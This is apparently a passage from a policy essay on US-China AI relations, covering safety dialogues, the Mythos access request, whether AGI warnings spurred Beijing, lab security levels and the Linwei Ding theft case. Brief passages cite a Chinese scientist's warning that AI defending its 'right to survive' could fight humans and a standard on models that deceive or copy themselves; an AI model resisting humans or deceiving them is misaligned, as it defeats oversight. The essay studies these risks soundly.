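The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). In the early 1960s, Washington shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a warhead without authorisation. An accidental or unauthorised explosion could have started a war that neither government wanted. The Pentagon's general counsel publicly described the locks in a speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Bucknall and colleagues, who cite Ding's study, add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

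Later locks were more complicated and more deeply built into the warhead, so explaining them in useful detail might also reveal how the warhead worked. Ding argues that complex safety technology is harder to share because a written description is not enough. Scientists have to work together closely, which requires some trust. American and Russian laboratories built that trust after the Cold War, and from 1994 to 2005 the two countries exchanged techniques for keeping warheads safe and secure.

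Washington was more cautious with China. Chinese experts were interested in American help with the locks in the 1990s, but American officials held back because they feared disclosing too much about their own weapons to scientists they had worked with much less. A narrower exchange between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories, mainly on guarding and tracking nuclear material, began in 1994. It ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The committee listed contacts with American laboratory scientists among China's methods.

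Hawks can fairly cite the Cox committee as a warning about laboratory exchanges with China in particular. But the earlier case weakens the argument against all sharing, since Washington helped the Soviet Union, a much more dangerous rival, at one of the worst moments of the Cold War. The two cases differed largely in what Washington shared. An official could explain the principle of a lock in a speech, while scientists had to spend years together to share the later techniques. For AI, this supports sharing the principles of a compliance check and being much more careful with testing methods that people learn by working together.

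AI is a harder case than nuclear locks in one respect, because some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

### What Washington learns

Some former officials think the United States gains information from talks. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that dialogue was "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures, according to Chow. She warned that without dialogue Americans would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it could also confirm Chinese experts' suspicion that joint evaluations are a way to spy on their companies.

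American officials learned about Beijing's attitudes to AI risk at the 2024 meeting in Geneva. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese treated runaway AI as an academic concern. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Negotiators can use this information, but Chinese officials had also expressed these attitudes in public, and it doesn't cover the abilities of Chinese models. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic", blamed its failure on poor preparation and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations.

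The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has had longer to produce results. David Edelman, a former US official who now directs a project on technology and national security at MIT, drew on seven years of it when he told Hass that it took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He said the Chinese participants were worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He also thought it significant to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for the government to keep up. Hass found that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others achieved a good deal.

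*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), by MacCarthy and Schonander, credits the dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva talks and cites a 2026 Brookings report on the risks from non-state actors as evidence of progress. If Hass is right about Geneva, the preparation was not very effective, but the participants can at least point to a published account of shared concerns. Edelman's own claims for such dialogues are modest, namely that outside experts can spend time on ideas that busy officials cannot, and that governments can deny any connection to the results.

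Americans can learn more about Chinese technology by testing it than through a safety exchange, because many leading Chinese models have open weights that they can download and examine without Beijing's consent. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a risk evaluation of one of these models, Kimi K2.5, which found that it refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Since the best American models are closed, China probably has more to gain from technical talks about models. The United States has more to gain from hearing how Chinese officials make decisions, which is much harder to observe from outside.

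Neither side's gains are well documented. Critics have not publicly identified a safety meeting from which China took a model or a technique, and American agencies allege theft mostly by other routes, such as distillation. The lack of a public case is not conclusive, because governments often keep such discoveries secret and a useful hint in conversation leaves little trace. It is stronger evidence against the claim that China gets whole models from talks than against the claim that it gets ideas. American officials may also have learned things in talks that they cannot reveal, but without examples Chu's claim remains plausible but unproven.

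### The request for Mythos

In one public case, someone used a dialogue to seek American technology. In April 2026, at a Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's staff to let Beijing use Mythos, and Anthropic refused. The New York Times reported the exchange in May, and Exame's *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026) notes that the request did not come from the Chinese government. The request still alarmed the National Security Council, and some Trump officials saw it as further evidence that Beijing would use any channel to get the best American AI, according to Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*.

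The critics are right that an informal meeting gave someone an opportunity to make a request. The deniability that Edelman values makes such requests low-risk, because a think tank can ask for something that a government would rather not be seen to want, and Beijing loses nothing if the company refuses.

But the request shows that AI companies can talk to Chinese experts without giving them access to models. Anthropic had released Mythos only to the US government and about 40 organisations, and its staff could discuss AI risks with Chinese experts without changing that list. Its restrictions on China predated the meeting, and in September 2025 it had extended them to companies abroad that might be under Chinese control, according to 自由時報's *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026). Asking in person did not give the Chinese representative any influence over Anthropic's answer.

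One refusal does not show that every participant would be as careful. A request for access to a famous model is easy to recognise and turn down. But a researcher might answer a smaller question about an unpublished testing method without realising its value, and newspapers would probably never hear of it.

The later dispute over access to Mythos did not arise from a safety dialogue. In June 2026 the Trump administration told Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company complied by switching both off for every customer. Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (2026) attributes the order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, fears about cybersecurity and concern about unauthorised Chinese access.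 Two weeks later the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that China still had no access in August, a month before the official dialogue opened.

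## Whether warnings about AGI alerted Beijing to its value

Chinese officials can learn what Western safety researchers think without meeting them, because the researchers publish most of it. Some critics of the AI safety movement believe the published warnings do harm. They argue that saying AI could kill everyone, or let one country dominate the rest, also implies that it is the most powerful technology there is. A rival government may focus on the power and ignore the danger, or trust itself to manage the danger, and so spend more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Other governments then notice and hurry too, which speeds up the race the researchers feared.

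In *Information Hazards* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an "attention hazard" as the extra risk that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the best one, and public worry about a particular method shortens that search. If a country talks mainly about defending itself against viruses, its enemies may conclude that viral weapons are promising. Bostrom added that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because a rival who discovers it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. He acknowledged that studying existential risk, his own field, might do more harm than good, though he liked to believe otherwise.

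His concept covers only true information, so a critic who applies it to AGI accepts that AGI would be roughly as powerful as the warnings claim.

Holden Karnofsky, a longtime writer on AI risk and a funder of work on it, described the same problem from the point of view of the person giving the warning. On his blog, Cold Takes, he imagines telling a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The friend will not care about the danger without first believing that AI could be so powerful, so anyone giving the warning must begin with a message that might tempt people to race to build it.

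### The charge in the West and in China

The best-known version of the argument is about American and British companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field that tries to make AI systems do what their creators want, told TIME (2023) that he saw a 99 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", according to the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the British company DeepMind raise money when few people took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

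The philosopher Émile Torres notes in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that Altman was partly teasing, but thinks he was right. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded a yearly conference on advanced AI with the investor Peter Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Two of DeepMind's founders spoke there in 2010, and afterwards Thiel gave them $1.85 million. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with connecting Thiel and DeepMind.

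Some of this influence had little to do with warnings. According to Hagey, Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the "singularity", the moment when AI begins to improve itself rapidly, so anyone he won over while he held that view is not evidence that warnings speed up AI. Shane Legg is a better example, because in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, he called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" and kept trying to build it.

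The AI researcher Gary Marcus makes a related complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He thinks warnings that AGI was close gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus considers those warnings badly exaggerated, so he is describing hype rather than an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

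The Western case has named people, a dated meeting and a known sum of money. No comparable evidence linking a Western warning to a decision in Beijing has become public, and writers who think Beijing could come to see AGI's value usually expect something else to prompt it. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, calls China's apparent disbelief in AGI "an unstable parameter" because the Communist Party can redirect money very quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity. The trigger it describes is an American breakthrough that nobody could keep secret for long. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay on Gwern.net, warns of the self-fulfilling race that Ó hÉigeartaigh also fears. Both arguments depend on Beijing being easily alerted, but neither blames people who warn about safety.

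### What Chinese readers saw

In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, studied how mainland Chinese media covered four Western essays. Duff examined 61 Chinese sources, most of which had between 1,000 and 100,000 views.

| Essay | Main subject | Chinese sources | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner | Keeping American dominance through a national AGI project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
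| "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | How states could deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and others | A US-China race to superintelligence | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026), by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

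The readers were mostly people interested in technology and finance. The best coverage came from specialist accounts on the messaging service WeChat, two of which have millions of followers each. State-affiliated organizations showed little interest. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy", an essay on deterrence between states. Deterrence would more obviously interest a security official than the danger of an AI escaping human control.

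About 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essay they described. Only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, and only 18 percent of those covering Amodei's essay did. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of his essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". Duff attributes such changes mostly to editors' caution and their audience's interests, not to orders from the state.

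The cuts weakened the message most likely to provoke a race, that Americans wanted AGI in order to beat China, but left in the claim that AGI would be powerful. One WeChat summary of Amodei's essay promised "powers beyond imagination" and then compared them to a sword hanging over humanity.

"Situational Awareness" received a second wave of coverage about a year after it appeared, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reported strong returns. Duff also suggests that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 helped make AGI more prominent in China. In both cases, evidence that AI worked or made money drew attention that the original warning had not.

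Duff names no official document that cites any of the four essays. This is weak evidence that officials ignored them, since a government plan does not have to list what its drafters read, and all four are freely available in China. He cites research by Sheehan suggesting that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates and bring ideas from them into regulation. An idea could reach officials that way without their learning where it came from.

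Chinese scientists have also issued the same warnings. Wasil and Durgin quote Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist at Guangzhou University, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems defending their own "right to survive" could fight humans. In 2023 Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been better never to have discovered uranium. An official who heard him would have learned both that AI was dangerous and that it was in the same class as nuclear weapons.

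### Older and louder signals

Beijing had other reasons to value advanced AI, several of them older than the essays in Duff's study.

| Date | Event | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, at the board game Go | Demonstration |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player | Demonstration |
| July 2017 | China's State Council publishes a national AI plan | Chinese policy |
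| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China | American restriction |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Demonstration |
| Spring 2023 | An open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the strongest models | Warning |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness" | Call to race |
| November 2024 | A US congressional commission proposes an AGI programme | Call to race |

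Beijing's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 rules out the broadest version of the charge, because it came more than five years before ChatGPT made warnings about AI front-page news. Officials could hardly have drafted a national plan in the two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, but they had had more than a year to respond to its win over Lee. If Altman is right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding, Yudkowsky contributed indirectly to AlphaGo, but he did so by helping a company, not by alerting anyone in China.

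A critic can answer that the plan was about AI in general and that the warnings alerted Beijing to AGI in particular, but Beijing's later documents offer little support for this. According to Transformer, the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI blueprint, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, so this phrase may be less ambitious than it looks in English. The state has also made no concerted move to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious national AGI project would need.

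Secret programmes might look different. The heads of several Chinese companies also say they want to build AGI, but their spending suggests a smaller effort than their statements do. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The U.S. chip controls of October 2022 were probably a clearer signal to Beijing than any essay about AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls them the first of several "sweeping, unilateral" measures meant to slow China's progress. Bostrom's reasoning about hidden ideas also applies to goods, because a government that withholds chips at some cost to its own companies must think them very valuable.

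The controls also connect safety advocates to the charge more directly than their essays do. Transformer reports that the Biden administration's policy stemmed partly from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the policy, had researched existential risk at the Oxford institute that Bostrom led. If worry about AGI helped produce the controls, it may have alerted Beijing through American policy. But hawks who favour the controls cannot easily use this argument against safety advocates, because it also counts against the controls.

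### The calls for a Manhattan Project

The plainest calls for governments to race for AGI have come mainly from the security camp. In a widely discussed essay, Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that China's leaders would recognize AGI's value and argued that the survival of the free world depended on the outcome of the race. He wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy and to guard its laboratories better. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese people probably read about the essay. If public writing can alert Beijing, his essay seems at least as likely to do so as a plea to stop.

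In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. The newsletter's writer called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, so the comparison implied that AGI was a decisive weapon. Chinese officials had more reason to notice the recommendation than to notice a blog post, because it came from a body that Congress had created to study their country.

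American companies had used the Manhattan Project comparison earlier. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in federal funding so that OpenAI could keep pace. One of the officers came to regard the story as a sales pitch.

Some prominent figures in both camps saw the danger in such calls. Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired a national commission that urged a large increase in AI spending because of China. In March 2025 he, Wang and Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that an American bid for sole control of superintelligence could provoke Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack, as reported in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. The two camps also overlap. "AI 2027", for example, combines a story about losing control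 of AI with a detailed account of a race.

A little evidence suggests that talk of racing hinders Chinese advocates of caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is only one remark, but the participant was objecting to the call to race, not to warnings of danger.

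### Whether the warnings also spread caution

Defenders reply that the same texts brought concern about loss of control into Chinese policy. In early 2024 China's main cybersecurity standards committee told providers of generative AI to treat with caution any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The association that Chinese institutions launched in Paris a year later called in its founding document for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

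Western influence is easier to show in Chinese safety practice than in the wording of these documents. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed pledges that closely followed those Western developers had made in Seoul, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory used software from Britain's AI safety institute to run its risk tests. Chinese safety research has also grown quickly. But as of October 2025 the association had no staff or budget of its own, and Elmgren and colleagues judged that Beijing gave frontier safety lower priority than development and growth.

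The reply has the same weakness as the charge, since Wasil and Durgin do not trace the committee's wording to any Western text, and Fang had raised similar fears years earlier. Defenders also cannot credit Western writing with making Beijing cautious while denying that it could have encouraged Beijing's ambition, because the same article may convey both messages to the same reader.

Timing alone cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT in 2023, because ChatGPT and the loudest warnings arrived within months of each other. The best evidence would be the internal briefings that Chinese officials received, which would show whether their writers passed on the claim about AGI's power, the claim about its danger, or both. These are unlikely to become public soon. Meanwhile, researchers could interview the academics and company staff who advise officials and ask what first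 persuaded them that AGI mattered. They could also give Chinese readers different versions of the same essay, one without the danger and one without the rivalry, and compare how strongly each group favoured speed or restraint.

Government spending would be more informative than either. One would expect a state AGI programme with pooled computing power if the warnings mainly alerted Beijing to AGI's value, and binding limits on dangerous models and substantial funding for the safety association if they mainly spread caution. Beijing could do both, but so far it has publicly done little of either.

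## Whether the safety community neglected Chinese espionage

If Chinese leaders decide AGI is worth having, they may find it cheaper to steal than to build. Critics say the AI safety community did little to prevent this. In their account, people who feared superintelligence discussed treaties and red lines while the companies they worked for or advised left model weights and research secrets open to Chinese theft.

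The best-known critic, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was himself a safety researcher who had worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He called for an American AGI project in his essay "Situational Awareness". In *Lock Down the Labs*, the essay's chapter on security, he wrote that the leading laboratories treated security "as an afterthought" and were handing the secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party. He blamed the companies more than the safety researchers, and he shared the researchers' fear of losing control of AI. He also argued for better security on safety grounds, because a thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards and a country whose lead has shrunk to a month or two has no time to be careful.

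### The memo at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's security. He thought it was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing weights or research secrets, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he showed the memo to a few colleagues and managers, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent it to a couple of board members. He said the board then pressed management about security, and management was very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him a formal warning and called his concern about the Chinese Communist Party "racist" and "unconstructive", according to his account in Futurism's *Puppet Masters*.

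The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that Aschenbrenner sent the board his memo after the breach. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach supported Aschenbrenner's view that OpenAI was easy to break into, but it was not evidence of Chinese spying.

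OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months after the warning. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information, who broke the news, reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, although it had already published a similar timescale. He also said the company told him that the memo was the reason it fired him instead of warning him again. NDTV reported that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that he was not fired over the issues he had raised internally and with the board.

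Outsiders cannot tell why OpenAI fired him, because they have only his word against the company's. But the spokesperson did not deny that he had raised security concerns with the board. The episode therefore counts against the claim that safety researchers ignored theft, and suggests that at least one leading company did not welcome the warning.

### What he thought China would steal

Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of model weights and of algorithmic secrets, the discoveries that make training work better. He thought weights would matter most once AI could do research by itself, because a country that stole such a model could use it to catch up at once. Algorithmic secrets already mattered in 2024, because companies were then developing the methods on which he expected AGI to depend. He roughly guessed that chip controls made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs,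 while the secrets could be worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He therefore thought it strange to restrict chips but leave the AI companies exposed to theft.

He also accepted that security would slow research. A measure that slowed one company by 10 percent would put it at a disadvantage, so each company has a reason to avoid it. The country would still gain if they all adopted it, because it is better off with research at 90 percent speed and its secrets safe than at full speed with everything stolen. Accelerationists who say any delay helps China would have to reject this trade-off or admit that some delays are worthwhile.

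He forecast that, without much better security, American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and nobody has publicly confirmed such a leak. DeepSeek's R1 is not clear evidence of a leak, because DeepSeek may have needed only to see that OpenAI's approach worked.

Marc Andreessen went further in a passage that Aschenbrenner quotes. He said he assumed that American laboratories were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting nightly downloads of all their research and code, but he gave no evidence. If he were right, Chinese models would probably trail American ones by less than the roughly eight months that government testers reportedly found in 2026. The gap is evidence against Andreessen's claim but does not disprove it, because a shortage of chips could explain part of the gap and spies might not share what they steal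 with commercial companies.

Gladstone AI, the Harris brothers' company, had better sources. It talked to more than 200 people, including staff at leading AI companies, for its 2024 assessment for the US government. It reported that many technical staff privately considered their employers' security too weak to stop a skilled and persistent thief. In 2025 it gave a similar warning about American AI data centres, many of whose parts come from China. Readers cannot check the anonymous opinions, but they came from insiders and match Aschenbrenner's account.

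### Warnings before 2024

People in the safety community had been worrying about theft for years. In June 2019, *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019) urged readers who wanted to prevent global catastrophes to consider working in information security, arguing that too few security experts understood catastrophic risks. Zabel and Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, but wrote unofficially. They posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. The discussion under the post described the people needed as specialists who could plan for targeted attacks by governments, not ordinary computer-support staff.

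In 2022, Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* asked the safety community to prioritise information security. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Heim at GovAI. In April 2023, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, added information security to its top career recommendations in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*.

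The dates do not fit the claim that work on treaties crowded out work on security, because the 2019 post came four years before the first IDAIS statement and the Bletchley summit. A few people appealed to the safety community early, but it was slow to treat security as a priority, and the main careers organisation took nearly four years to follow the first appeal.

Some members of the safety community also disliked how Aschenbrenner raised the issue of Chinese espionage. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 reply on the same forum, Deogin (2024) argued that describing AI as a contest for national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner feared more likely. Someone who accepts this objection to a race between countries can still want laboratories to guard their models.

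### RAND's five levels

RAND, an American research organisation that does much work for the Pentagon, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. They then gave the subject a common scale by defining five security levels, based on the attackers that a system should be able to stop. Jason Matheny, who had helped shape the chip controls, co-wrote an interim version published in 2023.

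| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Stopping an ordinary Chinese intelligence operation requires SL4, and stopping an all-out one requires SL5. A company could therefore reach SL3, a considerable achievement, and still be vulnerable to theft by the Chinese state, the threat hawks fear most.

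The 2024 report covers only weights. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research secrets and finds 44 kinds of attack. Secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can give one away in a short conversation. RAND's researchers describe the protection a given secret would need against a given attacker, and leave companies to judge which secrets deserve it.

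### What the companies promised

Seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House in July 2023 to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, but they did not say how capable a hacker they would plan for.

Their own safety policies were more specific. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required better security as models became more dangerous. In May 2025 the company adopted its third level of protection, which was meant to stop most criminals and other non-state groups, but not state programmes that specifically target the company or insiders working for a state. In its framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to strengthen security by the time a model posed a "high" risk, but did not specify which attackers it had to stop.

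Google DeepMind published its own scale of security levels, from 0 to 4, in May 2024. Aschenbrenner estimated that a company would need level 3 to resist a country like North Korea, and level 4 to have any chance against a determined effort by the strongest states. DeepMind put itself at level 0. He thought DeepMind probably had the best security of any AI company, because it could rely on Google's.

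The companies had a reason for leaving out the strongest states. Anthropic's policy concerned catastrophic misuse, and the company expected its tests to confirm that a model at that level would add little to what a government weapons programme could already do. This is a sensible way to decide whom to keep away from a model that might help build a weapon, but it doesn't address the hawks' main worry, which is that a state could use a stolen model to catch up commercially and militarily even if it gained little help with weapons. The companies wrote their safety policies to prevent disasters, and protecting the American lead was at most a side effect.

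It is hard to establish how secure AI companies are in 2026. They do not say publicly where they stand on RAND's scale, as the speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, points out. The Future of Life Institute's grades depend largely on what companies disclose, and its graders do not inspect data centres. Security specialists are still working out what the top level, SL5, requires. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first version, so a company claiming SL5 would have had no settled test to pass. Some commentators on safety forums doubt that anyone could protect a file in constant use from a top-priority Chinese operation for two years.

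There is even less evidence about spending. AI companies do not publish what they spend on protecting their weights, so outsiders cannot compare it with what they spend on safety research or training. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser described a shortage of people with the right skills, which more funding would not have fixed quickly. Companies plausibly underspent, because Aschenbrenner's 10 percent example explains why a commercial company would do so. But that incentive applies to every developer, whether or not it employs people who worry about superintelligence.

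### The case of Linwei Ding

In the best-documented theft, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he was founding. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They would have helped someone build the machines that train large models, but the government did not accuse Ding of taking a model's weights.

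In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of such proof, but the theft convictions stood. He called it a rare trial in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence of a necessary element, according to *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026).

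Prosecutors had evidence that Ding wanted Chinese government support. In late 2023 he applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing power. But the judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended during the thefts, and he applied months after the last one. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes a commercial recipient in China from the Chinese government.

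On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that this exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic" and "brazen" theft. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

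On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor that the department said had given Zhisuan its first funding, along with three related firms. MiraclePlus denied having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions are an official accusation that no court has tested.

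Ding's case confirms that an employee could take valuable AI secrets from a company that Aschenbrenner ranked among the best defended. Aschenbrenner's essay cited Ding's arrest as probably "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, since governments and companies have reasons to hide thefts and may not notice them all. But the Justice Department had called Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage, so the August ruling left it with no such convictions. Better protection of model weights would not prevent distillation, which is Washington's wider complaint.

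### Who asked for laws

The critics have a stronger case about the safety community's early reluctance to approach the government. The Harris brothers told Shapira that around 2020 several people at Open Philanthropy advised them not to talk to American officials about AI risk. The staff feared that officials would hear that AGI was powerful, ignore the danger and start a Manhattan Project to build it. This is the brothers' account, and it concerns AI risk in general more than spying. But if companies cannot keep out a determined state without the government's help, as Aschenbrenner argues, advice to avoid officials also delayed that help.

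By 2024 prominent safety advocates were asking for security rules in law. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to protect them from theft, including by state-backed hackers. Andreessen had said that China was probably taking everything, but his firm campaigned against the bill and helped defeat it. OpenAI also opposed it. Their opposition doesn't show that they were indifferent to theft, since the firm disliked the bill's liability rules and feared it would harm open models, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle frontier security.

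His firm also wants American companies to release open-weight models, which China can download without stealing anything. The two positions are compatible if only the closed models contain secrets worth protecting, but then he would have more reason to support rules for those models.

Other critics were more consistent. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to vet staff, test companies' defences and threaten leakers with prison. Gladstone asked Congress for a new agency to license the largest training runs. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan promised to help companies protect their work from spies but did not require them to protect it. California's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but sets no minimum standard.

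RAND has also studied how other dangerous industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, enforce security standards, and found that effective systems need capable institutions, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties for failure. The AI companies' voluntary policies contain requirements, but the companies mostly judge their own compliance. The charge of neglect is fair for advocacy around 2020 but mostly wrong after 2023, when safety groups supported legal duties that some of their accusers opposed.

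### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's human resources staff called it racist to worry about the Chinese Communist Party stealing secrets. A commentator in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* called that reply "totally absurd", and the criticism is fair if Aschenbrenner reported the reply accurately. China's intelligence services are a legitimate concern for any company with secrets, but treating employees as suspects because of where they were born is discriminatory.

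Such a policy would also deprive American laboratories of much of their talent, and some of the researchers they excluded would go to work for Chinese competitors. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States.

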